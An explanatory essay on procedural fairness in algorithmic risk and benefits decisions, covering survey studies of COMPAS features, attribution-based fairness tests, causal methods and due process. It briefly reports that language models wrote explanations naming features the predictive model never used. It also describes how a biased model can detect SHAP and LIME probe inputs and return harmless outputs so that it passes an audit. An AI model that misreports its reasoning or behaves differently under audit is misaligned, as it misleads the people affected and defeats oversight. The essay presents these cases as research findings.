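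The 2016 analysis gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost. A model with no features was correct for 55.6% of defendants. A model using only the number of prior offences was correct for 63.0% and had a process fairness of 0.95. The best model without age, gender or race reached 64.5%. The most accurate of the 512 models reached 68.1%, but its process fairness was only 0.12. A court that chose the model using only prior offences would get about 60% of the most accurate model's improvement over the model with no features. But it would make about 500 more mistakes per 10,000 defendants than with the most accurate model, and some would probably keep people in jail who would not have reoffended.

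These were simple models with nine features, so the exact loss won't carry over to other systems, but most of them probably have some loss. Di Bello and Gong used a computer simulation to study how the richness of the available information affects accuracy and fairness, and concluded that richer information drives improvement in predictive algorithms.

The 2018 study also compared process fairness with outcome fairness. It measured outcome unfairness by adding the gap between white and non-white defendants in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates (the share of actual reoffenders whom the model misses). In both datasets, every model with high process fairness also had high outcome fairness. The researchers found that the features people accepted carried little information about race, and warned that the link would not hold where such features carry more. Part of the link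 may also come from how the measures are defined, since a model with no features gets a perfect score on both. High outcome fairness did not imply high process fairness, since the most accurate model in the 2016 analysis did well on outcome fairness but scored only 0.12 on process fairness.

The ratings varied with workers' political views but little with their gender or race. Very conservative workers found the COMPAS features fairer to use than very liberal workers did. Liberal workers' approval also fell much further than conservative workers' when a feature increased disparity.

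### Why people disagree about features

COMPAS itself asks about far more than the nine features in the public dataset. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the US about ten of its inputs. Of these, 196 were crowd workers and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the US population. Participants read that judges in Broward County were using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail, and rated on a seven-point scale whether it was fair to use each input. Among the crowd workers, the results were:

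| Input | What a defendant might have to answer | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | How serious is the charge? | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | How many parole violations? | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | Any hard drugs as a juvenile? | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | Trouble paying bills? | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | Good at sweet-talking people? | 46% | 44% |
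| Criminal attitudes | May a hungry person steal? | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Much crime nearby? | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | How many friends with an arrest? | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | Often feel left out? | 23% | 70% |
| Education and school behaviour | What grades in high school? | 21% | 71% |

The remaining workers gave neutral answers. More than half of all the workers rejected five of the ten inputs, although none of the ten is a protected attribute. A court that excluded only race and sex could still use a defendant's school grades, which seven in ten workers thought it unfair to use.

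The researchers wanted to know what lay behind these ratings. They proposed that people look at eight properties of a feature:

- relevance: whether it bears on the decision;
- reliability: whether anyone can assess it reliably;
- privacy: whether it is private information;
- volition: whether the defendant can change it by choice;
- causing the outcome: whether it can lead the defendant to break bail;
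- vicious cycle: whether using it can trap people, as when longer sentences for people with convicted friends produce more convicted friends;
- disparity: whether using it can harm groups that the law protects;
- group membership: whether belonging to such a group can cause it.

In a pilot survey, participants chose relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers, far more often than any reason related to discrimination. In the main survey, participants rated every input on all eight properties and on fairness. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict whether a person would call an input fair, based on that person's eight ratings. The model was right 88% of the time for the crowd workers and 87% for the panel. Always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time for the crowd workers.

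Relevance mattered most. Each extra point on the relevance scale multiplied the odds that a person would call the input fair by 2.47, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 71%. Each extra point for reliability, volition or causing the outcome multiplied the odds by between 1.18 and 1.29. Vicious cycles lowered the odds, and privacy lowered them slightly. The two properties most closely connected with discrimination had no clear effect.

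The researchers found that one model with one set of weights predicted most people's judgments well, which suggests that people reason in similar ways from a feature's properties to its fairness. They disagree more about the properties themselves, especially about causes, such as whether living in an unsafe neighbourhood makes someone more likely to break bail. The researchers are optimistic that, if this is right, better data could settle some of what look like moral disputes.

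The finding is good evidence that a person's ratings are consistent with one another, but weaker evidence that people judge a feature's properties first and base their view of its fairness on them. Someone who thinks it wrong to judge a defendant by his friends may call the friends' records irrelevant because she already thinks using them is wrong. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed how the group as a whole rated the properties, but people can reason this way without being prompted. "Relevant" can also mean either that a feature helps prediction or that a court ought to consider it, and data can show only the first.

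In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) repeated the survey with 2,157 crowd workers and six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. A model trained on one kind of decision predicted fairness judgments about another with about 80% accuracy, so the pattern is not specific to bail. But most of the eight properties added little. When Albach replaced relevance with the plainer statement that a feature increases accuracy, that property alone usually predicted people's judgments better than any combination of the other seven.

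This makes the optimistic conclusion more plausible in one respect, because developers can measure whether a feature improves accuracy. It also suggests that many people who call a feature fair mean mainly that it improves predictions. But accuracy doesn't fully explain these judgments. In the 2016 survey, the promise of better predictions doubled support for using race, yet 58% of the workers still did not call it fair.

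More recent work confirms the ranking of features and the political divide. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020, later revised) surveyed 329 people in the US in December 2021 about eight of the COMPAS features. On a seven-point scale, average ratings rose by about a quarter of a point with each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point in total. Liberals and conservatives ranked the features in almost the same order, but disagreed more about how bad a feature must be before a court should leave it out.

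The 15% of survey participants who had attended a bail hearing (about 48 people) rated juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. This result is only suggestive, because the group was small and the researchers tested 80 associations of this kind, of which about one would reach the same level of significance by chance. It would be important if it held up, because people who have seen the process first-hand may know something about juvenile records that the general public doesn't.

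### Whether a model should ignore race and sex

The most familiar rule about features is that a model should not use protected attributes. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, and lawyers call it a blind procedure. One argument for the rule is that a court should treat people as individuals. If a model uses race, its score for a Black defendant depends partly on what other Black defendants have done.

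Predicting from race does mean judging a defendant by what others of the same race have done, but predicting from prior offences also means judging them by what others with the same number of offences have done. All statistical prediction works this way. The argument against using race therefore needs a further reason why grouping people by race is worse than grouping them by criminal record. Plausible reasons are that nobody chooses their race, and that governments have a long history of using it to harm people.

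A more practical argument is that blindness is a clear rule, and if courts allowed exceptions, deliberate discrimination would be easier to disguise as statistics. US law comes close to this rule for race but is less strict about gender. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS in sentencing even though the tool may take gender into account, reasoning that considering gender improved accuracy. The court did not decide whether the practice violates equal protection.

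Ignoring sensitive features often fails to achieve what people want from it, partly because other features act as proxies for them. Facebook offered advertisers a tool that found users similar to the people on a given list, and it later agreed to remove certain demographic features from the tool's inputs. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* tested both versions with lists that were skewed by gender, age, race or politics. Both returned audiences with similar skews, even though the modified version had no access to those features.

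Withholding gender or race from a model can also hurt the people this is supposed to protect. Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 40% of men and 20% of women reoffend, and there are equal numbers of each. A model without access to gender, or any proxy for it, gives them all a risk of 30%. If the court detains everyone above 25%, it will detain all the women, although their actual risk is below the limit. Similarly, if police arrest Black men for minor offences that they overlook in white men, three prior arrests are weaker evidence of a Black defendant's risk, and a model without access to race will overstate that risk.

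A person usually makes the final decision, which further complicates this view. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants made decisions with the help of a model's predictions. Predictions that used gender-specific information could reduce the average gap between men and women in the participants' decisions. This may be because people who receive predictions that leave out gender apply their own assumptions about it.

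Including a protected attribute does not always help, however. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review gives the example of an algorithm that decides which patients need medical care. If the medical records alone lead to errors that are balanced between income groups, leaving out a patient's income group makes the results worse, regardless of how someone weighs accuracy against fairness. If the errors are skewed against one group, whether leaving out income group makes the results worse depends on that weighting.

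In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 US adults to test whether people still want blind models once they hear these arguments. Half were asked whether a pretrial decision tool should consider race, and half were asked about gender. Without further information, 90% preferred the tool that ignored race, most of them strongly, and 65% preferred the tool that ignored gender.

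Other participants first read a short passage in which "some experts" made the argument about arrests, or a similar argument about women's lower rates of violent crime. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other), their answers averaged close to 0 for both race and gender. So the passage removed the average preference for blindness but did not create clear majority support for using race. The effect was about the same among 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

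A third group of participants saw how many defendants each tool would release. Support for using race rose with the number of Black defendants it would free. When the tool that used race would release fewer Black defendants, answers were almost the same as those of people who had no information, which suggests that most people had already assumed that using race would have this effect. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people value blindness as a means to better results for disadvantaged groups rather than as a principle.

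That conclusion fits many of the participants but probably not most of them. When the researchers offered two reasons for keeping race or gender out, about three-quarters of those who had no information chose the one about treating people as individuals over the one about results. The passage gave only one side, and people answered immediately after reading it. The groups were also small. In the main sample, 126 participants received no information and 120 read the passage, with each group split between race and gender. However, similar results from computer scientists and lawyers make a fluke unlikely. The experiment shows that opinion on blindness can change quickly, but not where it would settle after a proper debate.

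Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, found more persistent disagreement. Across two experiments, 1,193 people rated tools that helped choose whom to interview for a job or release on bail. People of all political views liked a tool that treated all groups the same and disliked one that favoured historically privileged groups, but they disagreed about one that favoured historically marginalized groups. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral tool, while conservatives rated it as badly as the tool that favoured the privileged. For bail decisions, participants split along racial lines.

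Lima and colleagues had some participants first read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups. This made no difference to their views of the tool that favoured those groups. Nyarko and colleagues may have found a different result because their passage presented race as a way to correct a mistaken prediction, and many of their participants who came to prefer the tool that used race said it would be more accurate. The tool that Lima and colleagues described gave preference to one of two people with similar records, and someone could easily object to that while accepting the use of race to correct a prediction. Lima and colleagues also did not name the groups, and found that participants disagreed about who, if anyone, is marginalized. That disagreement is partly factual, but a general statement of the facts did not resolve it.

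### Whose judgments should count

The process fairness score depends on who is asked. In the survey of ten COMPAS inputs, the panel that resembled the US population was more likely to call an input fair than the crowd workers were, 57% of whom were liberals. The proposal leaves open whom to ask, though Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say that crowd workers may not be the right group and that a court could ask experts instead.

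The 2016 survey had a more serious imbalance. Of its 100 workers, 84 were white and 3 were black, while 51% of the defendants in the data were black. Evidence from outside the US is also limited. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms, and 23 of them took place in the US alone. Attitudes to privacy or family background could easily differ elsewhere.

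There is a good case for giving extra weight to the views of people with direct experience. A bad feature harms defendants, and they may notice things that others miss, such as how easily a teenager in some neighbourhoods gets a juvenile record. But they also have an interest in the result, as do potential victims of crime. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recommend that oversight boards include people with different political views and people with experience of the decisions being overseen. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover what a board should do when its members disagree.

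A vote would not settle the matter. The five residents in the city's survey approved each feature by majority but still rejected the model as a whole. The process fairness score avoids that problem because it covers the whole set of features, but someone must still decide what score is high enough. If the city required unanimity, one resident could veto any feature, and if it required only a majority, up to half of the residents could consider the model unfair. The experiments with short passages show that the answers also depend on what people know, so whoever writes the survey has some control over the result.

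A developer can still use a survey as a warning. If 71% of people think it unfair to use school grades in a bail decision, a court should have a very good reason to use them. It is much less safe to conclude that a feature is fair because most people approve of it. In the 2016 survey, 83% of workers thought it fair to use prior offences even if this made black people more likely to get a high-risk assessment. A defendant whose record is long because police patrol his street every night could reasonably reply that the workers were not the ones at risk, and that their agreement doesn't make the record a fair measure of what he will do.

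## The view that fairness lies in how the model reaches its decisions

A model can use an approved feature in different ways. Suppose two cities buy models that use the same three features: declared income, address changes and household size. One model counts address changes the same way for everyone. The other counts them heavily against people on low incomes and ignores them for everyone else. A survey about the three features would give both models the same process fairness score, although a poor applicant might object only to the second.

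In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang, Tang and Yao make this objection to feature lists. They add that surveys are expensive, hard to repeat for every new task, and likely to produce different results in different populations. They propose examining how the model reaches its decisions instead.

### Similar people, similar reasons

In their definition, a model's process is fair between two groups if it reasons similarly about similar people. For a person *x* in one group and a person *x′* in the other:

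if *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≈ 0, then *D*(Φ(*x*), Φ(*x′*)) ≈ 0

Here Φ(*x*) is the model's reasoning about *x*, *d* measures how different two people are, and *D* measures how different two pieces of reasoning are.

A neural network's "reasoning" is a long chain of arithmetic, so the researchers need something simpler to compare. They use feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Their main method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the city's model scores applicants 0.30 on average and one applicant 0.70. SHAP divides the difference of 0.40 among her features, perhaps 0.25 for address changes, 0.10 for income and 0.05 for household size. To find these shares, the software enters her values into the model one at a time, using other people's values for the rest. It records how far each feature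 moves the prediction and averages the results over every possible order.

A similar applicant in the other group might also score 0.70, but with 0.05 from address changes and 0.30 from income. Wang and colleagues would count this difference in how the scores were reached as a sign of an unfair process, even though a measure of outcomes would show no difference between the two applicants.

Their test has four steps:

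1. Pick 50 people at random from the first group and find the most similar person in the second group for each. Repeat this in the other direction to get 100 pairs.
2. Calculate the attributions for everyone in the pairs.
3. Measure the gap between the two groups' attributions.
4. Shuffle people between the two groups many times and measure the gap again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The model fails if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

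The measure in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A formula called a kernel gives any two people's attributions a similarity score, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Then:

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If all three averages are 0.9, the result is 0. If the average between the groups drops to 0.6, the result is 0.6. This measure can detect differences that comparing the two groups' averages would miss, such as when a feature has no effect in one group but raises half the scores and lowers the rest in the other.

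However, the third step compares the two sets as wholes, without regard to who was paired with whom. If the model treats two pairs unequally in opposite directions, the differences can cancel out. Wang and colleagues also define a version of fairness for individuals but leave measuring it to future work.

### Results on nine datasets

The researchers tried the test on one artificial dataset and eight real ones. For each, they trained one small neural network that should pass and another that should fail. The first used only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute. The second clearly favoured one group, counting membership in that group in a person's favour and membership in the other against them. Ordinary training did not always produce such a model, so the researchers had to make four of the datasets more unequal and, on two others, reward the model for widening the gap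 between groups.

The table gives the average p-value over ten runs and the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Wang and colleagues treat a gap below 0.10 as fair.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Should pass: p-value | Gap | Should fail: p-value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.943 | 0.079 | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| Dutch (sex) | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
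| LSAT (race) | 0.990 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.267 |
| COMPAS (race) | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.367 |
| German (sex) | 0.525 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| KDD (sex) | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.104 |
| Bank (marital status) | 0.994 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| Default (sex) | 0.993 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Artificial | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The test separated the two kinds of model on every dataset. But this result is somewhat circular, because the researchers decided which models should pass by assuming that acceptable features make a process fair, which is close to the view they reject.

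The COMPAS model that should pass the test scored a perfect 1.000, but the share of defendants it predicted would reoffend differed by 18 percentage points between African-American defendants and everyone else. This can happen because a rule that counts every prior offence equally gives the same reasons for a Black and a white defendant with the same record, while still flagging more people as likely to reoffend in whichever group has longer records. The test compares only similar people, so it can't detect unfairness in how they came to have those records.

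Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary COMPAS model on all seven features in their data, including race. It passed their test with a p-value of 0.619, and they present it as a counterexample to the feature-based view. They are right in principle, since a model can take a defendant's race as an input and give it almost no weight. But 0.619 is less reassuring than it looks. If the two sets were ordinary random samples from one population, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But matching makes the sets unusually alike, and shuffling undoes the matching, which is probably why so many models scored close to 1. Compared with those scores, the model that used race did noticeably worse than the one that didn't.

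A p-value is also a poor measure of how unfair a model is. It measures how surprising a gap would be if chance alone had produced it, which depends on the number of people in the test. When the researchers varied the number of pairs from 10 to 500, the test became reliable at catching unfair models only as the number rose, so a supplier could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people. With the number fixed at 100, the p-value is more informative. It fell as the researchers gradually increased the weight that simple models gave to the protected attribute.

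Someone must also decide which people count as similar. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and the researchers searched for pairs among the 200 they set aside for testing. Many pairs were not very similar, so their attributions differed even though the model was supposed to be fair. Searching all 1,000 people raised the p-value from 0.525 to 0.708.

More data would not fix the definition of similarity. Wang and colleagues put every feature on a common scale and measure the straight-line distance between people, which treats every feature as equally important. They also turn categories such as occupation into numbers, so the distance between a nurse and a driver can depend on which numbers the software assigned. A city could choose a better formula, but it would still face Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's moral question of which cases are alike.

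### Repairing a model that fails

To find out why a model fails, Wang and colleagues run the test on one feature at a time. In the artificial data, this identified the protected attribute and its proxy in every run. In the Adult data on US income, it always identified sex and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife". In some runs it also identified race or weekly working hours.

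The simpler repair is to delete these features and train the model again. Average accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.5%, and the demographic parity gap narrowed. This works well, but it again relies on a list of acceptable features, now chosen by a statistical test instead of a survey. The two methods might give different results, since most people would probably accept weekly working hours as a feature for predicting income, but the test sometimes rejects it.

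In the other repair, the researchers continue training the existing model with an added penalty for sensitivity to the features they have identified. This lost more accuracy, 1.8 percentage points on average and 3.0 on the Dutch and German data, but in the example they plotted, the adjusted model stayed closer to the original than the retrained one did.

Dimanov and others introduced the penalty in 2020 to show that a developer could make a protected attribute look unimportant in a model's attributions while the model's outcomes remained unfair. Wang and colleagues reply that reducing a sensitive feature's influence does improve the process, and that they also penalize its proxies. Their reply is reasonable if the test finds all the proxies, but if it misses one, the repair could make an unfair model harder to detect.

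### Training a model to reason consistently

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, build a comparison of attributions into the model's training. Their attribution method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference person, gradually changes that person's features into the applicant's, and adds up how much each feature moves the prediction along the way. The result depends on the choice of reference person, and Popoola and Sheppard make use of this dependence.

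For an ineligible applicant in the city, their method would calculate one set of attributions relative to the average ineligible person in group A and another relative to the average ineligible person in group B. It rescales both sets so that only the relative importance of the features matters. Any remaining difference adds to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

total loss = prediction error + λ₁ × difference in attributions + λ₂ × outcome unfairness

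The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much each kind of unfairness counts.

On four datasets, this reduced the difference in attributions by between 65% and 82% compared with ordinary training, with little change in predictive performance. Six other methods did much worse on this measure, but none was designed to improve it. The COMPAS result needs particular caution. The new method reduced the difference from 0.193 to 0.034 in the main comparison, but in a separate experiment on the same data, ordinary training produced a difference of only 0.030, which the new method reduced by just 24%. The models also predicted reoffending almost perfectly, while those of Wang and colleagues were right about 68% of the time, so one of the features may have directly indicated who had reoffended.

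It is also doubtful that the penalty measures consistent reasoning. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey also by Popoola and Sheppard, works out what the penalty does to a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Apart from the rescaling, the penalty depends only on each feature's weight and the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature. A linear model applies the same weights to everybody, so in the ordinary sense it already reasons about everybody in the same way. The penalty would still discourage it from using address changes if ineligible people in group A tend to move more often than ineligible people in group B. That may be a good idea, but it is closer to a restriction on proxies.

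### How far attributions reveal a model's reasoning

All these methods assume that attributions describe what the model does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this assumption can fail badly for methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference value, and the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether it relies on a misleading feature.

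The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't make every attribution useless. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the city wants to know whether address changes count more heavily against group A, it can alter the number of address changes in real applicants' files and see how far the scores move in each group. This answers the question more directly than comparing attributions.

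Correlated features also make SHAP's results harder to interpret. In a segregated city, SHAP may have to combine one person's race with another's postcode, producing a combination that few real people have. According to the survey, the method also divides the credit between race and postcode, so a small attribution for race may only mean that postcode received most of the credit.

The choice of explanation method can also change whether a model is judged fair. Wang and colleagues found that SHAP and two other attribution methods gave almost perfectly correlated results, but they tested only simple models, for which the results can differ little. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) measure whether one group's explanations are less stable than another's. According to their survey, SHAP alone showed no significant difference between groups in data on reoffending (p = 0.96), but SHAP combined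 with another method, LIME, showed a significant one (p = 0.002). An institution that tried several methods could report whichever one made its model appear fair.

A dishonest developer can also hide a model's bias from an audit. The survey describes experiments in which a biased model detected the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create and returned harmless outputs for those inputs only. The attributions looked fair, but the model still discriminated against real people. The survey concludes that methods applied after training are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". This argument applies to auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. An auditor who can inspect the code and the training data should be harder to fool, so a city that buys a model has good reason to demand that access in the contract.

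Language models can add their own errors when they turn attributions into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this on several datasets, including one about students' performance. Three language models cited a student's health as a reason for the prediction, although their instructions stated that the predictive model had not used it. Protected attributes appeared in fewer than 7% of the texts, and outside the student data almost every mention was a disclaimer that the predictive model had not used them. Still, a student who received one of the false explanations would misunderstand how the system had assessed her.

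### Removing objectionable causes

Even an accurate attribution doesn't show whether a feature's influence is acceptable. Tang and colleagues address this in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2024). They treat an automated system as a small version of a social institution and apply two of Rawls's principles to it. They take the first, fair equality of opportunity, to forbid arbitrary influences on a prediction. The second, the difference principle, gives priority to the least advantaged.

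This method needs a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. People then mark each arrow as objectionable or neutral. An objectionable arrow can start from an attribute that isn't protected, such as height. Men are taller than women on average, which is not unjust, but an employer who prefers tall people for no good reason adds an objectionable arrow from height to hiring.

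Earlier causal methods calculate the effect of a protected attribute along the objectionable routes and force the total to zero while fitting the model. Tang and colleagues show that this can change influences to which nobody objected. They use a linear model with five variables, but four are enough to show the problem. Suppose a lender's scores follow these equations:

*M* = *A* + *C* + noise

*Y* = 2*A* + *M* + *C* + noise

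*A* is sex (1 for men and 0 for women), *C* is age, *M* is length of unbroken employment and *Y* is the loan score, all in convenient units. Sex and age are unrelated. The lender objects to sex and unbroken employment affecting the score but accepts the influence of age. Being a man adds 2 points directly and 1 point through employment, so the total effect is 3.

There is more than one way to reduce the calculated total to zero. The lender could remove both sex and employment from the second equation. When it fits the model again, the weight on age doubles from 1 to 2, because older people have longer employment and age now stands in for it. Or the lender could keep employment but remove sex from both equations. Employment then stands in for sex, and if sex and the noise in *M* have equal variance, the weights change as follows:

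| Model | Sex | Employment | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Without sex or employment in the score | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Without sex in either equation | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues call such side effects "disguised procedural unfairness". The lender had accepted a weight of 1 for age. It has no argument for a weight of 2 or 0, and the requirement that the total effect be zero gives it no reason to prefer one to the other.

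They fit the model without any fairness constraint and change only the inputs to the objectionable arrows. Each of these arrows receives a fixed value, called a reference point, which is the same for everyone. The neutral arrows work as before. In the lender's case, the score becomes 2*a*\* + *m*\* + *C*, where *a*\* and *m*\* are the reference points, and age keeps its weight of 1. If a reference point changes a variable that affects others, the model recalculates those too.

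Suppose the lender objects to the effect of sex on employment but accepts the effect of employment on the score. The recalculation then replaces each woman's employment record with the model's estimate for someone of her age and the reference sex, so a woman who has worked much longer than the model predicts loses credit for the extra time.

To satisfy the difference principle, Tang and colleagues choose the reference points that give the least advantaged group the best average prediction. In a linear model, this raises everyone's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so it helps nobody if the lender has a fixed number of loans to give. In more complex models, the choice of reference points can change the ranking because the effect of one feature may depend on another.

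They tested the method on the Adult data, treating women as the least advantaged group and a predicted income of more than $50,000 a year as "approval". When they marked only the arrow from sex to income as objectionable, the best reference point was "male", and women's approval rates rose by less than 3 percentage points. When they also marked the arrow from marital status to income, the best reference points were "female" and "married", applied to everybody. Approval rates then rose by 39 points for women who actually earned less than the threshold and by 45 points for those who earned more. For men, the increases were 32 and 27 points.

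These large benefits for women come partly from approving many more people of both sexes, including people whose actual income was low. A lender that used the method might approve many loans that borrowers couldn't repay. Tang and colleagues don't report the overall effect on accuracy, which makes it hard to compare their method with simply lowering the approval threshold.

The reference points can also be hard to justify to the people they affect. In another test, the researchers predicted which low-income people in California, Florida and New York had public health coverage, and treated people with disabilities or related difficulties as the least advantaged. The causal graph and the objectionable arrows were the same in all three states, but the best reference points differed. For the effect of sex on income, the best reference point was "male" in California and New York and "female" in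 Florida. For the effect of education on coverage, it was fifth grade in two states and seventh grade in the third. Tang and colleagues interpret some of these values as evidence about which disabilities attract more discrimination. That interpretation seems too strong, because the search selects whatever values raise the predictions, whether or not discrimination is the reason.

The link to pure procedural justice is also weaker than it first appears. Tang and colleagues set no target for each person's prediction, but they choose the procedure by how well the least advantaged group does on average. By contrast, the gamblers in Rawls's example of pure procedural justice don't set the odds to give a particular player the best expected result.

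The method depends most on deciding which arrows are objectionable, which can't be determined from data alone. For the Adult data, the researchers took their list of problematic routes from earlier papers. They acknowledge that the method may not work without such guidance or when too few variables are available. It also doesn't apply directly to systems with feedback. This could rule out the city's screening if the city keeps retraining the model on new investigations, because the model determines whom the city investigates, and those investigations supply the labels for the next model.

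### Consistent rules that are still bad

A perfectly consistent model can still give people good reason to complain. If the city flagged everyone born on an odd-numbered day, its model would reach its decisions in the same way for similar people in both groups and could easily pass the test of Wang and colleagues, but the rule would be absurd. A more realistic danger is a model trained on the decisions of investigators who were too harsh on everyone. It would reproduce their harshness consistently, so a comparison between groups would not reveal the problem.

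Consistency is one of Leventhal's six rules for a fair procedure, and it doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose the city's file still lists a job that an applicant lost in March. The model can treat her exactly as it treats everyone else with the income on file and still be wrong about her. She needs a way to see the file and someone with the power to correct it.

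## The view that a fair process gives people reasons and a hearing

The applicant whose file still lists the job she lost in March objects that the city acted on a mistake and never let her point it out. She may have no objection to the model's features or how it uses them. The view that best fits her complaint is that a process is fair if the institution tells people what it is deciding and why, hears their side, and lets them contest the result.

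By procedural justice, lawyers usually mean something like giving people reasons and a hearing, so Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object to the term's narrower use in machine learning. Their example of that use is Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' work on input features. They would ask instead whether people can contest a system's results and whether the institution took proper care.

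Xiang and Raji are right about the legal meaning, but that doesn't make features the wrong thing to study. The city chooses its features before anyone gets a hearing, and the official who hears the case usually can't remove one from the model. An applicant who thinks it's wrong to count address changes against anybody would get little from a hearing about how many times she moved.

### What the city would have to do

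US law has long required government agencies to give people notice and a hearing before taking away important benefits. The law professor Danielle Citron sets out these requirements in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Notice must cover the issues to be decided, the agency's evidence and how it will decide. The hearing must come "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". For the applicant with the outdated job, the safeguards might look like this:

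- Notice: before her payment stops, a letter tells her that a computer score has selected her for investigation, which records the city used, and how to respond.
- Explanation: the letter adds that she scored 0.64, that the limit is 0.6, and that the job on her file raised the score most. Without that job, she would have scored 0.45.
- Hearing: she shows her dismissal letter to an official who has not worked on her case and who must consider it before the city acts.
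- Appeal: if the official refuses to lift the flag, someone outside the office reviews the decision and can correct the file and order the city to pay what it owes.

One safeguard may do little without the others. If the letter doesn't mention the job, she may bring rent receipts to the hearing instead of evidence about the job. If the hearing is six weeks after her payment stopped, she may already have missed the rent.

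### Citron's technological due process

Citron argues that automation undermines these protections even where the law provides them. US administrative law traditionally gives a person notice and a hearing when an agency decides her individual case, while a general rule involves no individual hearings but is usually open to public comment in draft. Software blurs this distinction because programmers often change rules as they translate them into code, and the software then applies the changed rules to individual cases. The programmers of Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, changed more than 900 rules. One error imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

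Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who receives food stamps. She loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her benefits, but the state's automated benefits system, CBMS, classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have written a rule that wrongly excludes everyone who stays with relatives. The system also includes a question about whether she is a "beggar", which has no basis in federal or state policy. She can't tell which of these caused the decision, so she doesn't know whether to dispute the facts or the rule. She could have found out from an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, but CBMS didn't keep one.

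A hearing may not help her much either. Citron warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Courts disqualify hearing officers for having a personal stake in a case, but not for trusting software too much.

An expert could examine the code, but US courts would probably consider this too expensive. Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, they weigh the person's interest and the likely benefit of an extra procedure against the government's interests, including cost. In simplified form, the extra procedure is worth having if:

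reduction in the chance of error × value of what the person could lose > cost of the procedure

Suppose an expert would cost $20,000, the applicant could lose $1,500, and the expert's evidence would cut the chance of a wrong decision by 50 percentage points. The benefit is only $750, so the court refuses the expert. But if the expert finds a fault that affects 400 people in the same way, fixing it for all of them is worth $300,000. Citron argues that a court looking at one case counts the full cost of the expert and only a tiny part of the benefit.

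She therefore wants courts to count the benefit to future cases as well. She argues that agencies should keep audit trails, train hearing officers about automation bias, and make them explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies should also publish the source code and test the software on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) make similar demands for scoring systems, including testing by regulators and a meaningful chance for people to challenge a score that puts them in the wrong category.

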